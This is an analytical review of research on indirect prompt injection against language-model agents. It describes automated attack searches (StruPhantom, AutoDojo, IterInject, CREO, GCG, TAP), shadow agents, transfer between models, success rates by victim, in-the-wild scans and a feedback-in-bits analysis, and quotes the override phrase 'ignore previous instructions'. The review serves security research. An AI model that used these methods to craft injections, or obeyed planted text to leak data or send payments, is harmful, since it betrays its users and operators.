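When a search lets a language model rewrite a text several times, the text can become fluent and persuasive but lose the instruction it was meant to carry. This failure is common, and the off-topic check saves test runs by dropping such texts early.

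Step 5 uses the shadow agent's written reasoning, which an attacker rarely gets from a victim. A failed attack on a hosted agent produces an answer without the planted content and usually little explanation. The shadow agent's reasoning can show whether it skipped the planted cell as noise or read it and declined to act. Feng and Pan found that the full process did better for all three goals than a version that only mutated texts. For the website goal, the full process reached nearly 90% by the twentieth round.

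### Choosing which set to improve

The selection formula comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known for its use in game-playing programs. In its standard form, each set receives the score

R/n + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has visited the set, R is the sum of the success rates it measured on those visits, and N is the number of visits to the parent node. The first term is the average success rate. The second is a bonus for sets that the search has tried only a few times, whose measured averages could be misleading.

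Suppose the search has visited the parent 10 times. It has visited set A seven times, with an average success rate of 0.9, and set B three times, with an average of 0.3. R is then 6.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Unlike the standard formula, the one in the main text of the StruPhantom paper divides N by n inside the logarithm, so the bonus is √(2 ln(N/n)).

| | Set A | Set B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
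| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.30 | |
| Bonus, standard formula | 0.81 | 1.24 | |
| Score, standard formula | 1.71 | 1.54 | A |
| Bonus, formula as printed | 0.84 | 1.55 | |
| Score, formula as printed | 1.74 | 1.85 | B |

With the standard formula, the search returns to the set that works, but with the printed one it returns to the set that mostly fails. The difference grows over a long search. After 300 visits out of 1,000, B's bonus would shrink to 0.21 under the standard formula, because its average would be well established by then. It would stay at 1.55 under the printed formula, because the bonus there depends only on B's share of the visits.

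An appendix to the paper gives the standard bonus but makes a different change, replacing R with the latest success rate instead of adding that rate to the total. It still divides by the number of visits. If set A's latest success rate is 0.9, its first term is 0.9/7, or about 0.13, so a good set loses points just because the search keeps returning to it. The program that produced the results may not contain either change. The comparison with the mutation-only version tests the refinement step, so it doesn't measure how much the tree contributed.

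### Results by victim

Feng and Pan tested eight victim agents by running a data-frame agent and a vector-database agent on each of four language models. They counted an attack as successful if the victim's response contained the content the attacker wanted.

| Victim | Website, hand-written texts | Website, after search | Fixed sentence, after search | Python code, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
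| Qwen-turbo, data frame | 50% | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen-turbo, vector database | 75% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GLM-4, data frame | 50% | 50% | 94% | 19% |
| GLM-4, vector database | 44% | 69% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, data frame | 0% | 13% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, vector database | 44% | 94% | 100% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, data frame | 13% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, vector database | 25% | 44% | 47% | 25% |

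The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 92.0% "across two real-world tabular agents", against 62.5% for hand-written texts. Both averages cover only the website goal on the two victims that ran on Qwen-turbo, the same model as the shadow agent. Across all eight victims, the average for that goal was about 60%, against 37.5% for hand-written texts.

The six victims on other models better show how well the attack transfers. Their average for the website goal rose from 29% to 49%, a gain of 20 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the gain on Qwen-turbo. Much of the gap between Qwen-turbo's 92% and their 49% does not come from the search, since Qwen-turbo was also far more likely to obey the hand-written texts. An attacker who guesses the wrong model therefore loses only part of the benefit of searching.

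How an agent handles tables also had a large effect. After the search, the website attack succeeded in 75% of attempts against vector-database agents and 44% against data-frame agents. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 94% and 13%. This fits the explanation that a data-frame query often omits the planted cells, whereas a similarity search can rank them highly. An operator could therefore reduce the risk considerably by changing how the agent reads files, without changing the model.

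These percentages come from small samples. Most are multiples of 6.25%, as 16 trials per cell would produce, for instance from eight texts tried twice. With 16 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The difference between the two GPT-3.5-turbo agents is too large to be chance, but the rise from 25% to 44% on Claude 3.5 Haiku could be.

The researchers' scoring of the code goal also has a weakness. A language model can add two six-digit numbers without running code, so a correct sum in the response doesn't prove that the agent executed the attacker's instruction.

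Other file types gave similar results. For the website goal, the search raised the success rate from 34% to 70% on Excel files, from 35% to 60% on XML and from 30% to 63% on JSON. Feng and Pan also built their own agents on Coze and Doubao, two commercial platforms run by ByteDance, and got them to recommend the non-existent website. They show one successful run on each platform, which establishes that the attack can work on a hosted service, but they give no success rate.

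The victims are old by the standards of late 2026, and all four models are small or early. Feng and Pan also don't give a total number of queries. If the search tests each text separately, a round can need up to ten tests: one for the new text, one for its revision and eight for the whole set. Twenty rounds would then take up to 200 tests, each with several runs, though the paper doesn't specify how many. All of these runs use the shadow agent rather than the victim.

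### AutoDojo: six rounds against the victim itself

*AutoDojo* tests each candidate on the victim, along with any defence the operator has installed, rather than on a shadow agent. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the model, but the operator can see every attempt.

The attacker can place text in one spot that the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review. The attacker doesn't know what users will request, so the attack must be universal, meaning that the same text works across different requests. If 16 different requests lead a banking agent to the same bill, and five of them end with a payment to the attacker's account, the text scores 5. The attacker can obtain this score by counting the payments that arrive, without seeing the agent's responses or knowing how many attempts failed.

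The search starts by scoring and ranking existing attacks, including a fixed hand-written text that comes with the AgentDojo test environments. It then runs six rounds of three steps each.

1. An attacker model reads the five best candidates and their scores. It works out why some did better than others and what kind of defence might be active, then recommends what to try next.
2. The attacker model writes one new text. Usually it changes a single element of a leading candidate, combines two candidates that partly worked, or rewrites one to match the surrounding document. If nothing has worked so far, it tries a new style.
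3. The search plants the text, counts the successes and adds the result to the list.

If an approach stalls for several rounds, the search forces the attacker model to change strategy. The main tests used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker model.

The paper describes this as "in effect, an evolutionary search". The ranked list is the population, revising a text is mutation, combining two texts is crossover, and the count of successes is the fitness. The main difference from StruPhantom is that AutoDojo relies less on chance. StruPhantom picks a mutation at random and tests the result, whereas AutoDojo's attacker model first reasons about what went wrong. The paper gives this as the reason six rounds should be enough.

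Six rounds, however, require many more than six victim queries. The main tests cover 21 attacker goals and 389 pairings of a goal with a user request. If each round tries every pairing once, six rounds take 2,334 complete agent runs, or about 111 per goal. Scoring the starting texts adds more runs. Each run can also involve several tool calls, and so several calls to the victim's model.

The results for agents without a defence show how much depends on the victim.

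| Victim's model | Fixed hand-written text | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

On three of the five models, the search did worse than the fixed text it started from. This is partly because the test requires AutoDojo to return a newly written text, even if one of the starting texts scored higher. A real attacker would keep whichever worked best. The paper also suggests that blunt commands work well when nothing filters them out, so subtler wording adds little. The search was more useful against defended agents, where it often got past filters that had blocked the fixed text.

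Success rates differ much more between models than between attacks. AutoDojo succeeded in about half of the cases on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but in only 7 of 389 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are closed and the attacker had the same access to each, so closed weights can't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5's training is a likelier reason.

Success also depended on how much the user left for the agent to decide. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 32% of cases where the request gave the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one stated in the request. It succeeded in 61% where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill, and in 79% where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the order makes sense, because anyone who can edit a document can influence the decisions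 a user delegates to it.

### A comparison at equal budget

The AutoDojo paper compares its attack with four earlier black-box attacks, giving each the same number of victim runs. TopicAttack writes a fake conversation that drifts from the user's topic to the attacker's instruction. RLHammer and PISmith use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model. AgentVigil mutates texts and selects among them with Monte Carlo tree search, much as StruPhantom does. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases, while the best of the other four succeeded in 23.1%.

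The comparison shows that an attacker with few victim queries does better with a strong attacker model than with training or tree search. It is less informative about which search method is best in general, because the budget was smaller than the earlier attacks normally use, a particular disadvantage for methods that must first train a model. When the developers gave RLHammer and PISmith their published training budgets, both improved against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo stayed ahead against eight of the ten.

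AutoDojo also had an advantage, because its starting texts included output from TopicAttack and RLHammer as well as the fixed hand-written text. That fixed text succeeded in 58.6% of cases on the same agent, more than any of the five searches, and an attacker could have copied it from the public test environment without searching.

### Other ways to evolve an attack

Three more attacks from 2026 use evolutionary search, and each defines population, variation and fitness differently. *T-MAP* (2026) studies a user who directly prompts an agent to do harm with its tools, so it is not indirect prompt injection. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plants instructions in documents and other content that an agent reads. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CREO, which places forged web pages among the results that a search agent retrieves, so that the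 agent gives a wrong answer or none.

| | T-MAP | IterInject | CREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 64 requests, one for each pairing of eight kinds of harm with eight styles of request | A ranked bank of disguises for the planted instruction | Up to 10 written strategies for forging a page |
| Variation | An attacker model adapts a successful request to another pairing, using a record of which tool sequences worked | An attacker model rewrites the text after a diagnosis of each failure, and the search adds new disguises | An attacker model rewrites a strategy after comparing successful and failed runs |
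| Fitness | Four levels, from refusal to completed harm | Four levels, from ignored to fully carried out | Share of 20 fixed questions on which the agent adopts the false claim or gives up |
| Size of search | 300 requests per set of tools | Up to 7 or 10 attempts per disguise | Three rounds after the first pool of strategies |

T-MAP and IterInject both give partial credit to a candidate that made the agent start on the attacker's instruction but not finish it. The search can then build on that candidate, as a player in the guessing game builds on the count of correct digits.

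T-MAP gives the clearest evidence that evolution itself helps. Against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, writing 300 independent requests produced completed harm in 10.0% of the 64 pairings, averaged over five sets of tools. Evolving 300 requests without studying the agents' actions raised this to 32.5%, and adding the diagnosis and the record of tool sequences raised it to 57.8%. But unlike a user, someone who plants text in a stranger's document usually can't see much of what the agent does.

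IterInject's gains on AgentDojo were smaller. On four recent models, it succeeded in 18% to 48% of cases, compared with 12% to 33% for hand-written texts. Of its 633 successes, 443 came from the original hand-written text, before any rewriting. Chen and colleagues also compared IterInject with AgentVigil, which they rebuilt because its code isn't public. IterInject did better on three models and slightly worse on the fourth, but the budgets were unequal. Read literally, the settings allow IterInject up to 70 attempts per case, seven for each of ten disguises, while AgentVigil gets 21.

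On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, hand-written texts succeeded in under 4% of cases on all four models, which left much more room for improvement. IterInject succeeded in 33% to 90%. In one set of tests, which aimed to make a Qwen3.5-27B agent take a harmful action, rewriting the plain instruction worked in 18% of cases and adding a disguise without rewriting worked in 24%. Doing both worked in 67%, so a good starting point and repeated feedback evidently reinforce each other.

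Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, in a sandbox. IterInject fully achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for the plain instruction. It got the agent to leak information and make a network request, but it never fully achieved any of the three goals that required lasting changes to files or memory. The target was weaker than the product's name suggests, because it ran on MiniMax-M2.1 rather than one of Anthropic's own models and the researchers had set it to approve every tool call automatically. The five successes also came from trying 39 disguises on each goal, and 46 of the 351 combinations worked.

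### When the defender learns the attacker's strategies

Wang and colleagues also tested CREO against a defender that responds to the attacks. They used five language models and three sets of questions that require several searches to answer. In the first round, the search agent had no warning. In each later round, its instructions described the strategies from the previous round, while the attacker kept evolving new ones. The table averages the results over all 15 pairings of model and question set.

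| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | Nothing | Round 1's strategies | Round 2's strategies |
| Agent relies on the forged page | 26.7% | 15.7% | 16.1% |
| Agent gives up because its sources conflict | 47.9% | 48.5% | 49.1% |

In all 15 pairings, the agent relied on the forged page for a smaller share of questions in the third round than in the first. The largest relative drop was on GLM-5.1, from 12–22% to 0–3%. The attacker kept evolving, but a written description of its earlier strategies more than offset its progress.

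The agent gave up about as often as before, and slightly more often on every model except GLM-5.1. Wang and colleagues count giving up as a success for the attack, since the user gets no answer. But their agents were especially prone to giving up, because they had standing instructions to refuse whenever retrieved documents clearly contradicted each other, and not to judge which one was more credible. Under such a rule, any forged page that plainly disagrees with a genuine one can stop the agent. An agent allowed to weigh its sources might give up less often, but it might also accept more false claims.

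CREO's attacker also has considerable advantages. The model that writes each forged page receives the user's exact question and the correct answer. The test system also attaches the question to the page when it scores the page's relevance, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it. Even so, CREO got agents to believe a false claim less often than AuthChain, an earlier attack that doesn't evolve its strategies. AuthChain did so on 51% of questions in the corresponding comparison, almost twice CREO's first-round rate. CREO did better overall only because it made agents give up far more often.

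Evolving the attacker's strategies did help when the defender stopped learning. In another test, Wang and colleagues warned the agents about the attacker's initial strategies and never updated the warning. Averaged across two Qwen models and three question sets, the share of questions that the agents answered correctly without relying on the forged page fell from 19% in the first round to 12% in the third.

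## The case that closed access is still a barrier

Most successful attacks on language-model agents so far have relied on either querying the victim many times or searching on a shadow agent that ran on the victim's own model. An attacker who can do neither has to search on a different model and hope that the resulting attack transfers. When Hofer and colleagues tried this in 2026 with a small open model, the attacks almost always failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

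Keeping the weights secret and restricting queries are separate protections. The evidence that restricting queries protects an agent is considerably stronger than the evidence for keeping the weights secret, which is weak.

### Two searches on the same tasks

Hofer and colleagues combined five user requests with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings, which gave 80 task pairs. They ran each search four times from different random starting points and tested each resulting text six times, because an agent doesn't always act the same way. This gave up to 1,920 tests of each method per victim.

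Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs the victim's weights. It surrounds a plain statement of the attacker's goal with 30 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, 15 on each side. The search tries to maximise

P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv)),

where x_fixed is everything the agent reads that the attacker doesn't control, x_adv is the planted text, C inserts that text into a document, and y* is a reply in which the agent agrees to the attacker's goal. At each step, the gradient estimates which token swaps would make that reply more likely. The search tests 256 swaps and keeps the best one. After 800 steps it has tested 204,800 candidates, and the result is usually a readable instruction surrounded by gibberish.

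Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the victim's responses. Its attacker model uses the victim's replies and tool calls to revise the candidates that a grading model scored highest. TAP tests at most 105 candidates per run, while GCG tests almost 2,000 times as many.

Both methods also have a universal version, which searches for wording that works when placed around any attacker goal. Hofer and colleagues developed this wording on 18 training pairs from three of the settings and held out the fourth, travel booking. A universal TAP run can need 105 × 18 = 1,890 victim responses, even if it tries each candidate only once per pair.

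| | Qwen3-4B (small, open) | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task at a time | 23.0% | under 1%, using texts found on open models |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1%, using texts found on open models |
| TAP, one task at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

More than 95% of individual attempts against GPT-5 failed, even when the attacker could query it. But universal TAP broke 24 of the 80 task pairs (30%) at least once in four runs. The single-task version had almost the same success rate per attempt but broke only about 14% of pairs, because more of its successes were repeats on the same pairs. GPT-5 therefore looks much safer against an attacker who gets one attempt than against one who gets several.

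The two models also failed in different ways. Texts that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B within the first two candidates. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and often asked the user for more details instead of acting. The texts that worked on GPT-5 resembled the document's ordinary contents or made the harmful action look like part of the user's task.

The success of an attack text can depend on the setting. Universal TAP's success rate on GPT-5 held up for new combinations of tasks within the training settings but fell to zero on travel booking. The rate barely fell on Qwen3-4B. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of agent will read the text is therefore at a disadvantage against GPT-5, the stronger model.

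### What secret weights add

The same study gives little reason to think that GPT-5 resists attack because its weights are secret. On Qwen3-4B, the method that used the weights succeeded about half as often as the one that didn't. Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient-guided swaps with random ones and left everything else unchanged. In the two settings they tested, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random swaps and about 25% with gradient-guided ones.

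A likely reason is that a gradient estimates the effect of a very small change, and text can't be changed by very small amounts. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one, and the effect of that replacement may differ greatly from the gradient's estimate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also calls current gradient methods for language models unreliable and recommends searching over text directly. Gradients are still sometimes useful, however. Against one defence meant to stop users from eliciting harmful content, the paper's gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, close to the 98% achieved by an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning.

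Weights also let an attacker run the model in private, so the main thing an attacker gains from open weights may be unlimited queries.

The comparison between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 also can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because GPT-5 is much more capable and has had different safety training. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run GCG on GPT-5's weights, so their results don't show how much easier GPT-5 would be to attack if it were open. Success rates on closed models differed widely in the AutoDojo tests, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

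The measured barrier also depends on the attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write the texts, universal TAP's success rate rose from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5 and from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B. When the search handled one task at a time, the rate against GPT-5 rose less, from 2.8% to 4.5%. Writing one text for many situations is harder, so it benefits more from a capable model. Both attacker models date from 2025, and an attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger ones.

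The grader was also inaccurate. Only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it passed had worked, so the search spent much of its effort improving texts that were not leading to successful attacks. With a more accurate grader, the search would probably have found more successful attacks in the same number of queries.

### Transfer from one model to another

The transfer test is better evidence for a barrier because the attacker could not query the victim during the search. Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B, covering 20 task pairs, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

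| Model that received the text | Single-task texts | Universal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where the search took place | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

Model family mattered more than size. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, yet the texts worked on it about a quarter of the time or more. A company that releases a small open relative of its closed model could therefore give attackers a useful stand-in.

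The main weakness of this test is that it used only GCG's texts. GCG fits its gibberish to one model, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to affect another model in the same way. An attacker without access to GPT-5 would be more likely to try readable texts, such as those that TAP wrote against Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues did not test whether those transfer.

A public competition provides the missing evidence on readable texts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a text usually had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

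| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 (closed) | 1–5% | above 10% on every one |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | above 10% | up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |

The repeat rate in the last row is the baseline for the other rates. Attacks often failed when repeated on the model where they had first worked, so a transfer rate of 50% can mean that they worked almost as often on the new model as on the original. The transfer rate from Qwen to Claude Opus 4.5 was still zero, so attackers who had developed their texts only on Qwen would have gained nothing against Claude Opus 4.5.

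Differences in robustness alone could produce much of this asymmetry. Suppose that 10 of 100 texts work on a robust model, and that the same 10 and 40 others work on a weak one. Every text that works on the robust model will also work on the weak one, but only 10 of the 50 that work on the weak model, or 20%, will work on the robust one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports roughly this pattern. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

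The choice of scenarios may exaggerate the difference. Competitors broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those may have been the easiest ones on every model. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 is also based on only 44 attacks. Competitors could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect deliberate reuse.

These results support only the narrower claim that an attacker who can develop attacks only on weak models has little chance against the most robust ones. They don't establish that closed access is a barrier, because a closed model can be very useful for developing attacks. Anyone with an account can develop attacks on GPT-5 and then try them on a different company's agent.

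Open models may also become better stand-ins as they improve, but greater capability does not guarantee greater robustness. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which studied users trying to elicit harmful content, found that attack transfer between open models depended on direction and that larger models were more promising places to search for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between capability and robustness across their models. A very capable open model that readily follows instructions in planted text would still be a poor stand-in for Claude Opus 4.5.

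#### Transferring strategies instead of texts

An attacker can also apply lessons from one model to another without reusing the exact words. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that attacks a series of training models and records which strategies worked, on what kinds of task, and under what conditions each one failed. Against a new victim, it selects up to three relevant strategies and has an attacker model write a text, which it then revises for up to ten attempts.

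PIMiner trained on GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was then tested on 30 AgentDojo cases against two models it had not trained on, and succeeded within ten attempts in 53.3% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates suggest that at least some attacks carry over between closed models.

These results do less to weaken the claim that query access matters. PIMiner learned its strategies by querying closed models, and it could still query each new victim up to ten times and learn whether the attack had succeeded. GPT-5.1 is also closely related to GPT-5, although such similarity was evidently not always enough, since PIMiner succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only one of the 30 cases despite having trained on two other Claude models.

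### What a real attacker cannot see

All of these experiments gave the attacker information that a criminal might lack.

| | What the attacker knew beforehand | What the attacker saw after an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one task at a time | The user's request, the files involved and the agent's tools | The agent's reply, its tool calls and a grade |
| Competition | The whole conversation up to the planted text, and the exact action required | The agent's response, and a verdict on request |
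| PIMiner, on a new victim | The user's request and the attacker's goal | The final reply, and whether the attack had worked |

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is more permissive than normal conditions. A real attacker would need separate research to learn details such as the identifier of an email or the names of an agent's tools. They therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks within a single agent turn.

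Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a document and sends it to a company, hoping the company's agent will forward private files. If no files arrive, the agent may never have opened the document, or a filter may have removed the planted text. The model may have ignored the instruction, or asked an employee to confirm the action. Each explanation calls for a different change to the text, but the attacker can't tell which one is correct.

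A search for effective text makes slow progress when the attacker rarely sees a result. If the agent reads one planted document in ten and the text works 5% of the time it is read, each document has a 0.5% chance of producing a visible result. After 20 documents, there is still a 90% chance that the attacker has seen none. With a text twice as effective, that chance is 82%. The attacker therefore has almost no way to tell which text is better, and so which one to develop further.

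This is the best argument that closed access protects deployed agents. It also applies to robots, since SEBA's attacker needed a simulator and a reward signal. How strong the argument is depends on how closely an attacker can reproduce the victim.

For a widely sold assistant, an attacker can often do this well. They can open an ordinary account, plant texts in their own documents, and watch what the assistant does. Wang and colleagues point out that the software around several coding agents is open source, and that Claude Code shows its user intermediate tool calls. An attacker can build a shadow agent from such software and run it on the victim's actual model through the public API. The weights remain secret, but the attacker gets most of the feedback assumed in the experiments.

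An agent that a company builds for its own staff is much harder to copy, because outsiders may not know its instructions, tools, filters or even which model it uses. They can still try a universal text, but Hofer and colleagues' failure on travel booking suggests that outsiders need to know at least what sort of work the agent does. Missing feedback is therefore a strong argument for the safety of obscure, private agents but a fairly weak one for popular products.

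Some goals do provide their own feedback, such as the payments that AutoDojo's attacker can count, but these signals leave every failure unexplained.

### What attackers have been caught doing

If automated search worked well on a small budget under real conditions, attackers would probably be using it. Public evidence mostly shows simple texts that people appear to have written by hand or copied, though it comes largely from web scans that would miss the best attacks.

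*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Google looked for known phrases, had a language model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number of texts were meant to steal data or delete files. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used published research on a large scale. But the number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

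*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. It confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Most were fixed texts that bluntly told the model to abandon its task. Only 13 were attempts to extract secret information. Site owners had placed more than three-quarters of the instructions, often to discourage AI systems from copying their content or to identify automated visitors.

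These planted instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Closed models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models did so in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). The test was limited because the models only summarised pages and had no tools they could use to do harm.

Both scans began with lists of known phrases, so they are poor at finding the attacks that matter most here. The texts that beat GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' study worked because they looked like normal document content, and a scan for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would probably miss them. The scans also excluded private emails and most social media, and a site can hide a planted text from the archive's crawler by showing it only to AI agents. An attacker who ran a careful search would therefore leave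 little trace in either dataset.

More recent reports describe clearer criminal intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda, another security company, had found emails that targeted both human readers and their AI assistants. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. However, a tool could be a collection of ready-made texts, and readers can't tell from a planted text how its author arrived at it.

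The public record is therefore too thin to establish how often real attackers use automated search. Even if few do, that may be weak evidence of the protection that closed access provides. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that automated attacks were slow and expensive and that expert humans routinely did better. Real attackers might have avoided automation because writing attack text by hand was easier.

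Attackers on the web now use fixed templates, but they could quickly switch to searching for texts that work. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that add instructions or markers to what the agent reads. The benchmark's fixed texts succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Today's attackers seem to be much closer to the lower figure, but their low success rate is poor evidence of how well the same agents would withstand a search.

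### An experiment that would settle the transfer question

No study has yet compared attackers who differ only in their access to the victim. A decisive experiment would give them all the same tasks, attacker model and number of candidates. It would include open models that are hard to attack among the victims, and hide their weights from some of the attackers. This would separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of robustness, which the comparison between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 confounds.

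| Attacker's access | What the attacker would do | What a better result than the next row would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and queries | Search on the victim, with gradients available | Secret weights protect the victim |
| Queries only | Search on the victim by its responses | Restricting queries protects the victim |
| A stand-in only | Search on another model, then submit the final text once | Searching elsewhere helps, so attacks transfer |
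| Neither | Submit a fixed hand-written text once | – |

The attacker who has only a stand-in for the victim model should try several: a small open model, a large one, an open relative of the victim, and a robust closed model from another company. The searches should produce readable texts as well as GCG's strings. Researchers should test each text several times on the model where it was found, since a text that works only half the time there cannot be expected to do better elsewhere.

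A fair comparison between models requires an attacker model that has not already been trained against some of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that comparisons between different models are unreliable in its tests of planted instructions, because Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, used an automated attacker trained against Claude models.

A second version of the experiment should hide the success signal and the user's request from the attackers. If the attacker who can query the target then did no better than the one working with a stand-in for it, the real barrier would be missing feedback, and an operator would gain more from hiding outcomes than from hiding weights.

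Success rates on robust victims are low, so the experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 5%, researchers would need about 590 independent cases for each attacker. Hofer and colleagues' transfer test used 20 task pairs. AgentDojo offers more than 900, but many share a user request and so aren't independent, which means researchers would have to write new pairs.

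## How success depends on feedback and on the number of attempts

Querying a victim helps an attacker only if the responses reveal which changes work. People disagree about how much protection closed access gives. Some think it gives little, because they expect a short search with useful feedback to be enough, while others think it is a barrier, because they expect real attackers to learn little from each attempt and doubt that making more attempts compensates for this.

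### Measuring feedback in bits

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as learning a hidden fact and measure in bits how much each response reveals about it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the guessing game with ten binary digits, identifying the correct string among 1,024 takes ten bits. A reply of "right" or "wrong" to the first guess gives only about 0.011 bits, because the attacker can be almost certain beforehand that it will be "wrong". A reply giving the number of correct digits provides about 2.7 bits, roughly 240 times as much.

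In general, let T be the hidden fact and Z everything the attacker observes after one query. The information that Z carries about T is

I(Z;T) = E[log₂( p(z,t) / (p(z)·p(t)) )],

where p(z,t) is the probability that response z and fact t occur together, and E is the average over all combinations. If the responses have nothing to do with the fact, p(z,t) equals p(z)·p(t), the logarithm is zero, and the attacker learns nothing.

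Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout the attack, that any randomness in a response is unrelated to the fact and to earlier responses, and that I is the most any one query can reveal. The attacker may choose each query after seeing the earlier responses. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, they also describe a test that needs about this many queries on average. After each response, the attacker works out how much likelier it would be under one answer than under the other. The attacker adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total and stops once the total is far enough from zero in either direction.

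Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an agent has a certain filter. If each response points to the correct answer 75% of the time, it carries 0.189 bits. The table compares the formula with the roughly 1/ε queries that Kaneko and Baldwin expect an attacker to need when responses reveal almost nothing.

| Failure probability accepted (ε) | 1/ε | log₂(1/ε) / 0.189 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 |
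| 1% | 100 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 53 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 71 |

Each tenfold cut in the failure probability multiplies 1/ε by ten but adds only about 18 queries to the other figure.

Neither column holds strictly. If a response revealed a yes-or-no fact with certainty, one query would be enough, yet the formula would still give seven for a failure probability of 1%. In the example above it gives 36, although a majority vote over 19 responses is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The published proof leaves out the attacker's initial uncertainty, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no fact. Including it lowers the guaranteed minimum in this example to five queries.

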